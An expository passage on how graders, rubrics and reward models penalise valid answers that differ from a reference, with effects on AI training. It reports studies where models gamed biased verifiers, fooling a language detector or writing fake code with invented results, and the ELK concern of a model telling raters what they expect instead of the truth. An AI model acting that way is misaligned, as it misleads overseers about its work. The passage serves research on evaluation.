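Automatic tests of code can also fail valid answers. A test can check what a program does without comparing its code with anyone else's, but programmers often write tests with one solution in mind. Suppose a task asks for a function that rejects negative numbers. The original programmer's version displays the message "value must be positive", and the test checks for those exact words. A program that rejects negative numbers with a different message fails, even though it does what the task asked.

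SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 programming tasks, has had this problem. A model receives a description of a software fault and writes changes to the code, which must pass every designated test. In 2026, OpenAI published an audit of some of the difficult tasks. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the audit found tests that reject valid solutions because they require specific implementation details or check for features that the task description never mentions. OpenAI also presented evidence that benchmark material had leaked into models' training data, and explained why it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores for its most advanced models.

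The audit is unusually clear evidence that valid outputs can fail, since people can often establish that a program works. It doesn't show how often this happens across the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected difficult tasks, and faulty tests can make a task look difficult.

Gerek and colleagues tried replacing the tests with rubrics. A model explored the existing code and wrote criteria that any correct patch should be able to meet. It was told how many lines the original programmer's patch changed but never saw the patch itself. An LLM judge then scored 7,291 patches against the criteria. When two patches for the same task were compared, one that had passed the tests and one that had failed, the judge scored the passing patch higher about 83% of the time.

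Among the patches that passed, however, those that resembled the original programmer's patch still scored higher. The gap was widest on criteria about which parts of the code to change. Hiding the reference from the rubric writer did not remove the advantage of resembling it. The model may tend toward the same solution as the original programmer, much as Doctor A and a colleague with the same training expect the same drug. The original patch may also have been in its training data. Or the patches that resembled the original may have been better in ways the tests missed, so the gap doesn't prove reference bias.

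A mathematical proof can be valid without sharing a step with the reference proof. For example, a reference might prove by induction that the first n odd numbers add up to n², showing that this holds for n = 1 and that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. Another proof uses the identity k² − (k − 1)² = 2k − 1, which shows that each odd number is the difference between two neighboring squares. Adding these differences from k = 1 to n cancels everything except n². If a marking scheme gave two points for the case n = 1 and five for the step to the next number, a grader who applied it line by line would give this second proof 0 out of 7.

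A reference proof also helps a weak grader less than a reference answer to a calculation does. The reference in the lease example supplies a figure that every valid method should reach, but a proof question already states the conclusion, so the reference mainly supplies one way to get there. It can still show a grader where the difficult step is and what a flawed proof is likely to skip. But a grader that can't follow an unfamiliar argument can do little more than check whether it takes the same route as the reference.

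Proof checkers such as Lean verify every logical step by computer, so they don't need a reference proof. They accept any valid proof of the stated theorem, however unusual, if someone has correctly translated both the theorem and the proof into the checker's language. No such checker exists for treatment plans or legal memos.

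## What models learn from scores that favor the rater's answer

If a rater takes two points off a valid answer in a benchmark, the model only looks slightly worse than it is, but in training the same penalty changes what the model writes. The usual training formula gives the size of that change for any assumed penalty. Nobody has measured the penalty for expert raters, so such calculations only illustrate the mechanism. Studies of actual training runs have measured several related effects.

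### Three experts and three good answers

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose surgeons disagree about how long to wait before an operation, and that waiting 0, 4 or 10 weeks would be equally good. Each of these is one expert's ideal answer. All three answers have a quality of 10, every expert takes off half a point per week of difference (L = 0.5), and there is no noise or difference in severity:

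| Answer | Expert who prefers 0 weeks | Expert who prefers 4 | Expert who prefers 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 weeks | 10 | 8 | 5 | 7.67 |
| 4 weeks | 8 | 10 | 7 | 8.33 |
| 10 weeks | 5 | 7 | 10 | 7.33 |

The four-week answer has the highest average only because it lies between the other two.

Developers usually want a policy to earn high rewards without moving too far from the model they started with. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, write this goal as the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting ones. The policy that best meets the goal is

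π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β).

Here π₀(y) is the probability of answer y before training, π(y) is its probability afterward, and r(y) is its reward. The sign ∝ means the results still need to be scaled to add up to 1. A smaller β lets the policy move further from π₀.

Suppose each answer starts with a third of the probability, the reward is the average score, and β is 0.2. Training multiplies the zero-week answer's probability, relative to the four-week answer's, by exp(−0.67/0.2), or about 0.036, and the ten-week answer's by exp(−1/0.2), or about 0.007. The model then recommends four weeks about 96% of the time, zero weeks 3% and ten weeks less than 1%, even though the zero-week and ten-week answers are valid and scored at most a point lower on average.

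The 96% depends heavily on β. With a β of 1, the four-week answer would rise only to 53%. Real training also stops before it reaches the formula's optimum, so the shift would be smaller but in the same direction.

The penalty can even favor a worse answer. If the four-week answer had a quality of 9.5, it would still have the highest average (7.83), and its share would rise from a third to about 66%.

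Answers outside the experts' range lose the most points. Waiting 14 weeks is 14, 10 and 4 weeks away from the three ideal answers, so it loses 4.67 points on average and needs a quality above 13 to beat the four-week answer. With a quality of 12, it would be clearly better than any of the experts' ideal answers, but it would average only 7.33 and tie for last place.

### One expert's habits or a compromise

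If the expert who prefers ten weeks did all the scoring, the rewards would be 5, 7 and 10. Training with the same β would then teach the model that expert's habit, and it would give the ten-week answer almost every time.

A reward model doesn't always learn individual experts' habits when only one expert scores each task. Its input usually doesn't identify the rater, so if developers assign similar tasks to experts at random, the model will learn something close to the experts' average, even though no two of them scored the same task. The risk is greater when one person covers a whole subject. If a single cardiologist scores every heart case, the model will learn that cardiologist's habits, because no other expert's scores offset them.

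Training on pooled scores teaches a compromise only under certain conditions. With a fixed deduction per week, the median ideal answer, which is four weeks here, gets the best average. If any departure, large or small, lost two points, all three answers would average 8.67 and training would leave their shares equal. If the experts were also unevenly split, the largest group's answer would have the highest average. In the earlier example, nine doctors preferred a calcium channel blocker and one preferred an ACE inhibitor, and the plans averaged 7.8 and 6.2 respectively. With equal starting shares and a β of 0.2, the ACE inhibitor plan would fall from half of the model's answers to about 0.03%.

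A compromise may also be a bad answer. If one surgeon would operate today and another would try ten weeks of medication first, operating after four weeks could interrupt the medication before it has time to work. The experts would then score the compromise lower for quality, but in the example it still wins unless its quality score falls by more than 0.67 points.

Clyde Coombs's ideal point model, in which people prefer whichever item is nearer to their own ideal, offers a way to keep the experts apart. In the PAL framework, Chen and colleagues write the chance that person i prefers output 1 to output 2 as

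P(1 over 2) = h(distance²(y_2, a_i) − distance²(y_1, a_i)),

where a_i is the person's ideal point and h is a function that rises with the difference and equals one half when the distances are the same. Training also learns how to represent the outputs so that distances match people's judgments. Each person's ideal point is a weighted mix of a few shared prototypes, so a limited number of comparisons is enough to place a new person.

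PAL works well when people's preferences differ. When Chen and colleagues put color filters on images to create two groups with different tastes, PAL predicted choices with 95.2% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a single shared reward. But on a real dataset of text summaries, five prototypes did about as well as one (59.7% and 59.3%). Chen and colleagues think the way researchers collect such data removes the differences. Raters are given strict rubrics for what to prefer, and the team behind the summaries kept only labelers who agreed well enough with its own preferred answers. Under a rule like that, Doctor B could be dropped for disagreeing with Doctor A, which would make the remaining scores look consistent.

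*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) presents PAL as a move away from fitting one reward to everybody, and asks what it means to align a model with "the people" if their preferences differ. Experts pose a further difficulty because some of their differences are preferences and others are mistakes. PAL could learn that Doctor A favors calcium channel blockers, but it has no term for answer quality, so it couldn't show whether that preference is justified.

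### How pairwise comparisons combine the experts

Many developers collect comparisons instead of scores. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study comparisons affected by hidden context, which is information the reward model doesn't receive, such as a rater's ideal answer. They prove that the usual Bradley-Terry fit then ranks answers by Borda count, the average chance that a rater prefers an answer to another one. The proof assumes unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs.

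In the surgery example, the four-week answer wins 67% of its comparisons with the other two, the zero-week answer wins 50%, and the ten-week answer wins 33%. Average scores give the same order here, but the two methods can rank answers differently.

A comparison doesn't record how strong a preference is. Suppose two doctors give plan X an 8 and plan Y a 7 because X uses their usual drug. A third doctor notices a dangerous interaction in X and gives X a 2 and Y a 7. Plan Y has the higher average, 7 against 6, but plan X wins two of the three comparisons, because a slight preference for a familiar drug counts as much as the discovery of a danger. For the same reason, a penalty too small to matter in scores can decide comparisons. If two plans are equally good and raters are perfectly consistent, deducting a tenth of a point from one plan decides every comparison between them. Real judgments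 are noisy, so the effect is less extreme in practice.

Answers that divide raters also do badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated answers with values from 0 to 1. Raters agreed on every answer below 0.8, but above that, half scored an answer at twice its value and half at zero. An answer at 0.9 therefore averaged 0.9. But its Borda count, roughly the share of comparisons it wins, works out at about 0.5, well below the 0.89 of an answer that everyone rated 0.79. The reward model they trained on such comparisons followed the Borda count, not the average. An unfamiliar treatment that half the experts admire and half reject could lose to a mediocre one in the same way.

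The result also depends on which other answers are in the comparisons. Suppose the surgery example also had answers of 11, 12 and 13 weeks, all with a quality of 10. All three experts prefer ten weeks to any of these, but the expert who prefers ten weeks to four also prefers each of these to four. The ten-week answer now comes first, winning 73% of its comparisons to the four-week answer's 67%, although two of the three experts still prefer four weeks to ten. If a model often produces slightly worse versions of one answer, comparing its outputs could favor that answer for no good reason.

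Siththaranjan and colleagues also give conditions under which comparisons do rank answers by their average value. The main condition is that raters' deviations from the average have the same distribution for every answer and are independent across answers. Ordinary noise may roughly meet this condition, but reference bias doesn't, because a rater's deviation depends on how far the answer is from that rater's ideal. They also prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone.

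### Extra credit for typical answers

Real preference data show a related bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang and colleagues tested whether raters reward such text even when it is no more correct. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. The researchers measured how typical each response was by calculating its probability under two base models, which are trained to predict text but haven't yet had preference training.

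They modeled the reward as

r = r_true + α × log π₀ + noise,

where r_true is the response's real usefulness, π₀ is its probability under the base model, and α is the extra credit for being typical. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other, each plus or minus 0.07. In the Bradley-Terry formula, an α of 0.57 means that if one response's average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) is one unit higher, a rater will favor it about 64% of the time instead of 50%.

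Substituting this reward into the training formula gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Among equally useful answers, only the first factor matters, and any α above zero exaggerates the starting differences. As another illustration, if α is 0.6 and β is 0.2, then γ is 4, and two equally useful answers that start at 60% and 40% end up at 84% and 16%. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from averages per token, so their estimate can't go directly into a formula for whole responses.

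A typical answer is roughly what most people would expect, so typicality bias may have the same effect as raters judging responses against an ideal answer they share. But among responses rated equally correct, the more typical ones may be clearer or better organized, and raters would then be right to find them more helpful. The study also doesn't compare responses with what each rater would have written. It is good evidence that raters favor conventional text among responses rated equally correct, but only indirect evidence that experts penalize answers that differ from their own.

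### Loss of variety after training

If such biases affect what models learn, models should give less varied answers after training, and researchers often find that they do. In *Verbalized Sampling*, models asked repeatedly to name a US state kept giving the same few, such as California and Texas. No state is a better answer than another, so quality can't explain the loss of variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when every option should have been equally likely, models gave the same one in more than 94% of calls.

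But raters' preferences aren't the only possible cause of this loss of variety. Zhang and colleagues note that rigid chat templates and training on example answers can also reduce variety, and that the optimization method itself tends to amplify majority answers. The 2026 paper links the collapse to training on instructions, which needn't involve preferences. The loss isn't universal either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that, depending on the model and dataset, outputs can be more varied than the human texts they should match.

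Models can still produce some of the missing answers after training. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several responses with a probability for each, instead of just one response. In creative writing, this increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. So a model that always recommends a calcium channel blocker may still be able to list the ACE inhibitor, but a user who asks for one plan won't see it.

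The loss can also limit later training, because reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces. *PRISM* (2026) describes how training stalls when repeated attempts are variants of the same solution, and how rarer but stronger outputs become harder to find. In the surgery example, the 14-week answer would face this problem as well as the distance penalty. The model might never produce it, even if new raters would judge it fairly.

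*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) simulates a model that is trained repeatedly on its own outputs, after a verifier selects those that fit the verifier's own reference data. The starting data contained a large group and a small one. When new outputs replaced the old data in each round, the small group disappeared completely in two of three conditions and almost completely in the third. When the old data stayed in the mix, the small group shrank but survived. Because the verifier selects directly for closeness to a reference, the simulation matches reference bias unusually well. But its data were drawn from simple mathematical distributions and included no answers for anyone to judge.

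### Correct answers that earn no reward

Mathematics allows a cleaner test, because researchers can check whether a rejected answer was correct. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined a widely used program that compares a model's final answer with a reference answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. They had a model attempt each problem in a large collection four times and collected about 226,000 answers that the program had rejected. Two language models rechecked these answers, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. The researchers checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and disagreed with the models on only one.

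Most of the wrongly rejected answers differed from the reference in language, formatting or notation. For example, a model might write a range as an interval where the reference used an inequality. This is a simple form of reference bias. Failing to match two ways of writing the same answer is a much cruder error than a doctor rejecting a valid answer because they prefer another drug.

During training, about 20% of the model's attempts were correct answers that got no reward. This is especially harmful on hard problems. The training method compares eight attempts at each problem, so if all eight get zero, the model learns nothing from that problem. Early in training, the program marked no attempt correct on 50% of problems, compared with 35% for the language models.

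Xu and colleagues then trained a small model, TinyV, to recheck rejected answers, and compared training with and without it. On a benchmark of answers that are hard to verify, the two models trained with TinyV scored 68.7% and 69.1%, compared with 58.6% and 62.7% for those trained with the strict program alone. On three standard benchmarks, using TinyV changed scores by about −1 to +5 points. The strict program graded those three benchmarks, which may have hidden some of the gain. The program was known to reject correct answers to the training questions, so the benefit would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

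In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on arithmetic problems with a verifier that rejected correct answers containing a particular formatting symbol, which models often used under a fair verifier. The models learned to avoid the symbol and then improved almost as much as under the fair verifier, but later. In a more extreme version, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. One model switched to Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers.

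So a systematic penalty on one valid form may do little lasting damage to accuracy if the model can switch to another form that earns the reward. Someone who looked only at final accuracy would conclude that the biased verifier had merely slowed training, although one of the models had stopped answering in English. By analogy, a model trained on Doctor A's scores might treat patients just as successfully but hardly ever mention ACE inhibitors. That would matter most for patients who can't take the other drug.

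*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* describes experiments that added controlled errors to the rewards of two other small models. Rejecting correct answers reduced accuracy faster than accepting wrong ones, and more attempts per problem didn't close the gap. Egashira and colleagues, in contrast, found that even random rejections mostly just delayed learning. The conflict may be smaller than it seems, because the studies used different models and tasks, and a delay can look like permanent damage if training stops early.

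The study by Egashira and colleagues comes closest of the training studies to isolating reference bias, because the rejected and accepted answers were equally correct and differed only in form. But the penalty came from an artificial rule, and the task was arithmetic. The TinyV comparison is more realistic, but it changed the verifier's overall accuracy, not only its treatment of one kind of answer. Neither study used scores from experts whose own answers were on record. Investigators could test the effect of such scores by training two copies of a model on the same medical questions, one with Doctor A's rubric and one with Doctor B's, and counting how often each copy recommends each drug. Other experts would have to judge whether the two copies' treatment plans were equally good.

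### Training with unreliable rubrics

Rubrics can carry one expert's answer into training through their criteria, but recent work has mostly concentrated on a different problem, judges that apply criteria inconsistently. In *RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a team at the Chinese company Tencent and three universities had an LLM judge decide five times whether each response met each criterion. They separated the variation in its verdicts into two parts:

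total variance = variance between responses + variance between repeated verdicts on the same response.

The first part can teach the policy about quality, but the second is noise. More than 40% of the criteria in their HealthBench training were unstable. The team then dropped criteria where score differences between responses probably reflected noise, which raised one model's HealthBench score from 46.2% to 49.7% and a larger model's from 69.7% to 74.3%.

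The filter doesn't correct reference bias. A criterion such as "recommends a calcium channel blocker" would pass because it is easy to apply consistently and separates responses clearly. Removing other criteria could even increase its influence. Under Doctor A's rubric in the earlier example, the calcium channel blocker plan scored 1 and the ACE inhibitor plan 0.5. If the judge couldn't decide consistently whether plans advised less salt, and the filter dropped that criterion, which had a weight of 3, the scores would become 9/9 and 3/9. The gap would grow from 0.5 to 0.67.

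Yin and colleagues also report that more than 95% of the filtered verdicts agreed with those of human experts. That agreement was about whether a response meets a criterion, not whether a good answer has to meet it. They also found that more consistent verdicts can be less accurate. When they removed the randomness from the judge's output, its verdicts became more stable, but agreement with experts fell by more than 15%.

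Other researchers change the criteria as the policy changes. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *EvoRubric* that a fixed rubric misses strengths and faults that first appear during training, and that a criterion can distinguish between responses while requiring something the task doesn't support. Their policy proposes criteria after reading its own responses. A frozen copy of the original model removes criteria with errors or unsupported requirements, and a reward favors sets of criteria that rank the responses the way the other sets do. Across five benchmarks, the smaller of their two models averaged 56.3 with this method and 52.9 with fixed rubrics.

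This reduces the dependence on one expert's rubric but may replace the expert's ideal answer with the model's. The policy generates both the responses and the criteria, and its frozen copy probably shares many of its tendencies. If every proposed set of criteria favors the same drug, their agreement will reinforce that choice. The method retires a criterion once every response satisfies it, but by then the policy has stopped producing the alternative.

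A policy can also earn points without giving the kind of answer the rubric's author wanted. Doctor A's rubric gives one point for a warning about swollen ankles, a side effect typical of the other drug. An ACE inhibitor plan could add that warning and raise its score from 6/12 to 7/12, even though the addition would make the plan slightly worse. A policy that tries many variations will tend to find such points.

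Egashira and colleagues tested what happens when a verifier wrongly accepts answers. When any output containing the word "Certainly" earned the reward, the model learned to begin with that word, and its accuracy stopped improving below the normal level. When the rewarded word was "python", the model began to write imitation program code with invented results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. How much accuracy suffered depended largely on whether outputs with the rewarded feature also tended to be correct. Features taken from an expert's answer usually do accompany good answers, at least at first, so accuracy seems more likely to stall than to collapse. However, the verifier's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly, so checking the rubric before training might not reveal the problem.

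### Predicting the rater instead of finding the truth

Giving a model points for matching the rater's answer rewards it for predicting that answer, even when the answer is wrong. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes a general version of this concern. Latent knowledge is information that a model has worked out internally but may not include in its answers to users.

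The main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People can see the vault only through a camera, so they train a "reporter" to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still there, using the AI's internal information. They reward answers that match their own conclusions from the footage. This could produce an honest reporter, which passes on what the AI knows, or a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the footage would conclude. Both give the same answers until a thief tampers with the camera. The AI may then know that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator says it is still there. If people can't detect the tampering, their rewards won't favor the honest reporter and may favor the human simulator.

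Expert scoring can create the same incentive. Suppose each question has one right answer, a doctor finds it 90% of the time, and the doctor accepts only outputs that match their own answer. A model that is always right gets the reward 90% of the time, while one that always predicts the doctor's answer gets it every time, even though it is wrong in 10% of cases.

A weak model couldn't exploit this because it couldn't predict the doctor's particular mistakes, but a stronger one might. Disagreement also becomes weaker evidence that the model is wrong as models improve. In the earlier calculation, a model as accurate as the doctor was right in 47% of their disagreements. If the model's accuracy rises to 99%, it is right in 91% of them, so a rater who treats disagreement as error would mostly be penalizing correct answers.

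### Recognizing an answer one could not have given

The main reply to this worry is that raters may recognize an answer better than their own when they see it. Finding the two prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone with a calculator can multiply them to check. A doctor who hadn't thought of a rare disease might still see at once that it explains all the symptoms, and order a test to confirm it.

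How much this helps depends on which answers the doctor accepts in the 10% of cases where the doctor is wrong. Let p be the chance that the doctor accepts the right answer after seeing it, and s the chance that the doctor accepts an output that repeats the doctor's own mistake. A model that is always right is rewarded in 90% of cases plus p times 10%, and a model that predicts the doctor's answer is rewarded in 90% plus s times 10%. Training therefore favors the model that is always right only if p is larger than s. If the doctor accepts the right answer 70% of the time but the familiar mistake 95% of the time, the model that is always right is rewarded in 97% of cases and the model that predicts the doctor in 99.5%. Showing the doctor both answers side by side may help, since the doctor then has to ask why they differ.

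The experiments on advice partly support both sides. Yaniv's students could tell good advice from poor, but the pathologists gave extra weight to AI advice that agreed with them, even when they and the AI were both wrong. Neither study measured p and s for the same raters.

Raters are probably best at recognizing valid answers that differ from their own when they can check them some other way, such as by running a program or looking up a cited statute. They are probably worst at it when an answer's results take years to appear. A doctor who reads an unusual plan for preventing a stroke ten years from now can check its drugs and doses against the guidelines. But where the guidelines leave the choice open, the doctor may have little to compare the plan with except what they would have done.

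## What reduces the penalty, and at what cost

Researchers developed most of the available remedies to make raters agree more, so they have mostly measured agreement. But raters can agree more without scoring valid alternative answers more fairly, as with marking schemes for law exams.

### Comparing outputs in pairs

Pairwise comparison doesn't remove the penalty for answers that differ from the rater's own, but it avoids one problem with rubrics, which can make one expert's choice of drug a requirement.

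Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, tested the two methods on 30 tasks from commercial legal practice, such as drafting a memo on how a merger affects employees' shares. A language model wrote answers at three quality levels. The team created the levels by telling the model to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including depth, precision and nuance. For each task, an attorney either scored one answer from each level with an expert-written rubric or compared three such answers in pairs. The 51 practicing attorneys produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons:

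| | Pairwise comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, judgments pooled by task | .908 | .150 |
| Pairs in which the higher level came out ahead (ties count half) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The gap between .908 and 66.9% comes from pooling. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels. If the comparisons are independent and each is right 66.9% of the time, a majority of the 17 will be right about 93% of the time. Pooling would strengthen a shared bias in the same way. If raters chose the more familiar of two equally good plans 60% of the time, a majority of 17 would favor that plan about 80% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

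The rubrics did badly partly because they mostly didn't measure what the prompts had changed. When the team compared answers from different levels on a single criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Better rubrics might therefore narrow the gap.

The attorneys' choices also partly followed length. The higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of pairs. The team later asked 12 of the attorneys to repeat 300 comparisons, with a new lower-level answer that was longer than the excellent one. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. This doesn't prove a bias toward length, because longer answers may contain more useful analysis and rewriting may have changed their quality. But it shows that raters' choices can depend heavily on something the investigators didn't mean to test. Resemblance to the rater's own answer could have a similar effect.

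*JudgmentBench* can't show whether comparisons reduced the penalty, because its answers were meant to differ in quality rather than to be equally good but take different approaches. The attorneys also didn't write their own answers. The .908 is good evidence that comparisons recover the order of quality built into the answers, but not that they reduce reference bias.

Comparisons also lose information. Nagl objects that a bare preference ranks an exam script against others but provides no reasons and no grade that would still hold with different candidates. In medicine, the better of two dangerous plans would still win. Raters in this study also had to choose a winner. Allowing ties would help only if raters recognized that the two answers were equally good.

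### Credit for reasoning, and separate paths

Nagl's 2026 proposal for law exams changes the standard that graders apply. If a legal dispute affects only the conclusion, the rubric gives points for the argument, whichever side the candidate takes. If a defensible decision adds or removes later steps, the rubric includes a separate path for it. An answer that takes an unforeseen path goes to the examiner.

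Doctor A's rubric could change in the same way:

| Criterion | Weight | Calcium channel blocker plan | ACE inhibitor plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a standard first-choice drug and explains why it suits the patient | 5 | met | met |
| Schedules a blood pressure check within a month | 3 | met | met |
| Advises less salt | 3 | met | met |
| Covers the chosen drug's main risks | 1 | met, by warning about swollen ankles | met, by ordering kidney and potassium tests |

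If both plans explain their choice of drug, both now score 12/12. Under the original rubric, the ACE inhibitor plan scored 6/12. The last criterion is worth one point on either path, although one drug needs a warning and the other needs tests. Nagl likewise recommends weighting paths so that equal performance earns equal points, even if one path is longer. In his example, a four-point question may make a six-point step unnecessary, so the examiner also needs a rule for the total.

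The rubric also has to distinguish candidates who wrongly decide that a step is unnecessary from those who have a defensible reason to think so. If an answer contradicts itself, the grader must not simply pick the path that earns the most points.

Crediting arguments may reduce agreement even as it improves fairness, because raters agree more easily on whether a plan names a particular drug than on whether its explanation is sound. An output could also argue well for a dangerous treatment. Nagl would define the gravest errors in advance so that good reasoning elsewhere can't outweigh them. Writing several paths takes more expert time, and a second path helps only if it really differs from the first. In translation, adding a second reference in a similar style did little to improve an automatic metric.

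Referral is for solutions that the rubric's author did not foresee. Under Nagl's proposal, an automatic grader would flag any such solution, even when its confidence in the grade was high. If the examiner then corrected the rubric, every script graded under the old version would be regraded on the changed criteria. Nagl also discusses reserving up to a tenth of the points for qualities such as a sound but unforeseen solution, with a written reason. In Doctor A's original rubric, a tenth is 1.2 points, which alone would not make up for the six points the ACE inhibitor plan lost.

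Referral can leave most of the grading to people. Nagl cites a calculus exam in which people had to grade about 70% of items for the overall grading to reach human accuracy. He also recommends that examiners form their own view before seeing the automatic grade, because second readers tend to move toward a grade they have seen. That is sensible, but an examiner who works out a solution first may then judge an unusual answer against it.

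Nobody has tested the proposal as a whole. Nagl suggests testing the grader on pairs of answers before it marks real scripts. The grader should not take credit away from a defensible alternative, should deduct points when an answer lacks its decisive reason, and should let a changed early decision affect later points only as the examiner's rule allows. No grader in his survey had been given the tests for alternative paths or follow-on errors. It is also unknown whether examiners would correct a confident but wrong suggestion from the grader.

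### A second expert who answers independently

GPQA, a 2023 benchmark of difficult multiple-choice science questions, had a second expert answer each question independently. That expert then saw the question writer's answer and explanation and commented on the question. The order matters because an expert who sees the writer's answer first may find it convincing and never think of another. PRBench's approval rate of 93.9% had this weakness.

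If the two experts' answers differ, the author's explanation can help the second expert recognize their own mistake, find one in the author's reasoning, or conclude that the question allows both answers. The second expert's independent answer is already on record, so others can see whether the expert changed their mind.

Benchmarks differ in whether reviewers see the reference answer before making their own judgment. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), an expert solved a sample of automatically generated problems, compared the results with the answer key and then checked the reasoning. The error rate in random samples was 3% for machine learning and zero for two finance benchmarks. *InsClaimBench* (2026) had two pairs of insurance experts judge about a tenth of its claims without the reference decisions or their rationales. Within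 each pair, the experts agreed on about 91% of judgments. Because they all applied the same written rules, high agreement was to be expected and is weak evidence about tasks with several valid answers. Reviewers for *FrontierScience* (2026), by contrast, read each question together with its answer and explanation.

Even independent experts can miss a less common alternative. Suppose a question has two valid answers, 90% of experts give the same one as the author, and none makes a mistake. There is then a 73% chance (0.9³) that three independent experts all match the author and the question appears to have only one valid answer.

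Expert checks find many faulty references. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six benchmarks. Of the 308 errors they classified, 194 came from faulty questions or reference solutions, 95 from graders that rejected correct answers, and only 19 from the model. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference had the same value in the form √6P/18. For four of the benchmarks, the physicists examined only questions on which the grader had rejected all of the model's attempts, so these shares don't describe the benchmarks as a whole.

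For one of the other two benchmarks, CritPt, the official solutions weren't available, so the physicists derived their own. They also rewrote some questions to leave only one valid answer. One question about a magnetic system didn't specify which of two standard conventions to use, and the resulting energies differed by a factor of four. Adding the convention made the answer unique without changing the physics. In other fields, the same repair can remove part of what a question is meant to test. If a medical question included an instruction to follow a protocol that starts with a calcium channel blocker, the ACE inhibitor plan would become wrong, but the question would no longer test the choice of drug.

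Validation can also remove such questions. *FrontierScience* discarded questions whose author and reviewer couldn't agree. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of hard academic questions, and confirmed 668, repaired 1,143 and labeled 689 uncertain. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections for the repairs, and other experts made the final choice. Unresolved expert disagreement was one reason for the uncertain label.

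Models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher on questions whose wording or reference answer Zhai and colleagues had corrected, which is strong evidence that the original scores were too low. But a benchmark that keeps only questions with one agreed answer avoids reference bias by leaving out the questions where it matters most. Zhai and colleagues did publish the uncertain questions with the reasons for doubt, and some of these could be useful for studying how raters treat valid alternatives.

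### Larger and more balanced panels

Adding experts from the same population doesn't remove a preference that most of them share. If the panel grew from ten doctors to 100, with 90 preferring a calcium channel blocker and 10 preferring an ACE inhibitor, the calcium channel blocker plan would still average 7.8 and the ACE inhibitor plan 6.2, though both averages would be more precise.

Developers could instead average the scores within each group of doctors, then average the two group means. Both plans would then score 7. This makes the averages less precise, because the one doctor who prefers the ACE inhibitor now counts as much as the other nine together. If the noise in each doctor's score has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of a plan's average rises from 0.32 to 0.53. Recruiting more doctors from the smaller group would fix this, but developers would need to know which groups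 exist.

Equal weight is also only fair if both approaches are valid. If the tenth doctor preferred an outdated drug, balancing the panel would reward a mistake. So developers need separate evidence, such as clinical guidelines, before they balance a panel.

### Training raters

Rater training is usually meant to give raters a common standard. In frame-of-reference training, raters discuss what counts as good performance, practice on examples and compare their ratings with a standard.

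The results are mixed. Kogan, Hatala and colleagues cite a meta-analysis from outside medicine in which this kind of training moderately improved accuracy. They also describe an eight-hour session for doctors, with live practice, that made ratings somewhat more accurate and less lenient eight months later. But short workshops had not improved agreement.

Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy*, randomly assigned 36 physical therapists either to online training in 90-minute sessions or to studying the scoring rubric alone. The trained group agreed better with the correct scores after training and at a later follow-up. In a study of 21 physicians by Weitz and colleagues (2014), described in the review *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, physicians trained in a 90-minute workshop were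 stricter than untrained ones but no more accurate.

*Workplace-based assessment*, a study of how raters judge performance, suggests that one reason training often disappoints is that it teaches raters to use a form but doesn't address the ideas of good performance they already have. In frame-of-reference training, raters are at least asked to discuss those ideas.

None of these results shows that reference bias fell. Such studies measure accuracy as closeness to a score treated as correct. In the study by Weitz and colleagues, an expert panel set that score. If the panel marks down a valid approach, successful training will teach every rater to do the same.

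Training aimed at reference bias would need different examples. Raters could score two equally good plans that use different drugs, check whether they favored the drug they would have chosen, and discuss which points they had deducted for real faults. The training should include bad plans too, because raters who have learned to tolerate differences may become slower to notice errors.

### Keeping experts' views apart

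Developers can also preserve disagreement among experts instead of averaging it away. Guha's *LegalBench2* describes a benchmark in which several attorneys rank responses through pairwise comparisons. It is based on the view that legal quality is a matter of degree and that experts may reasonably disagree about which response is better. Guha names building a separate leaderboard for each attorney as one research problem, but the published abstract gives no results.

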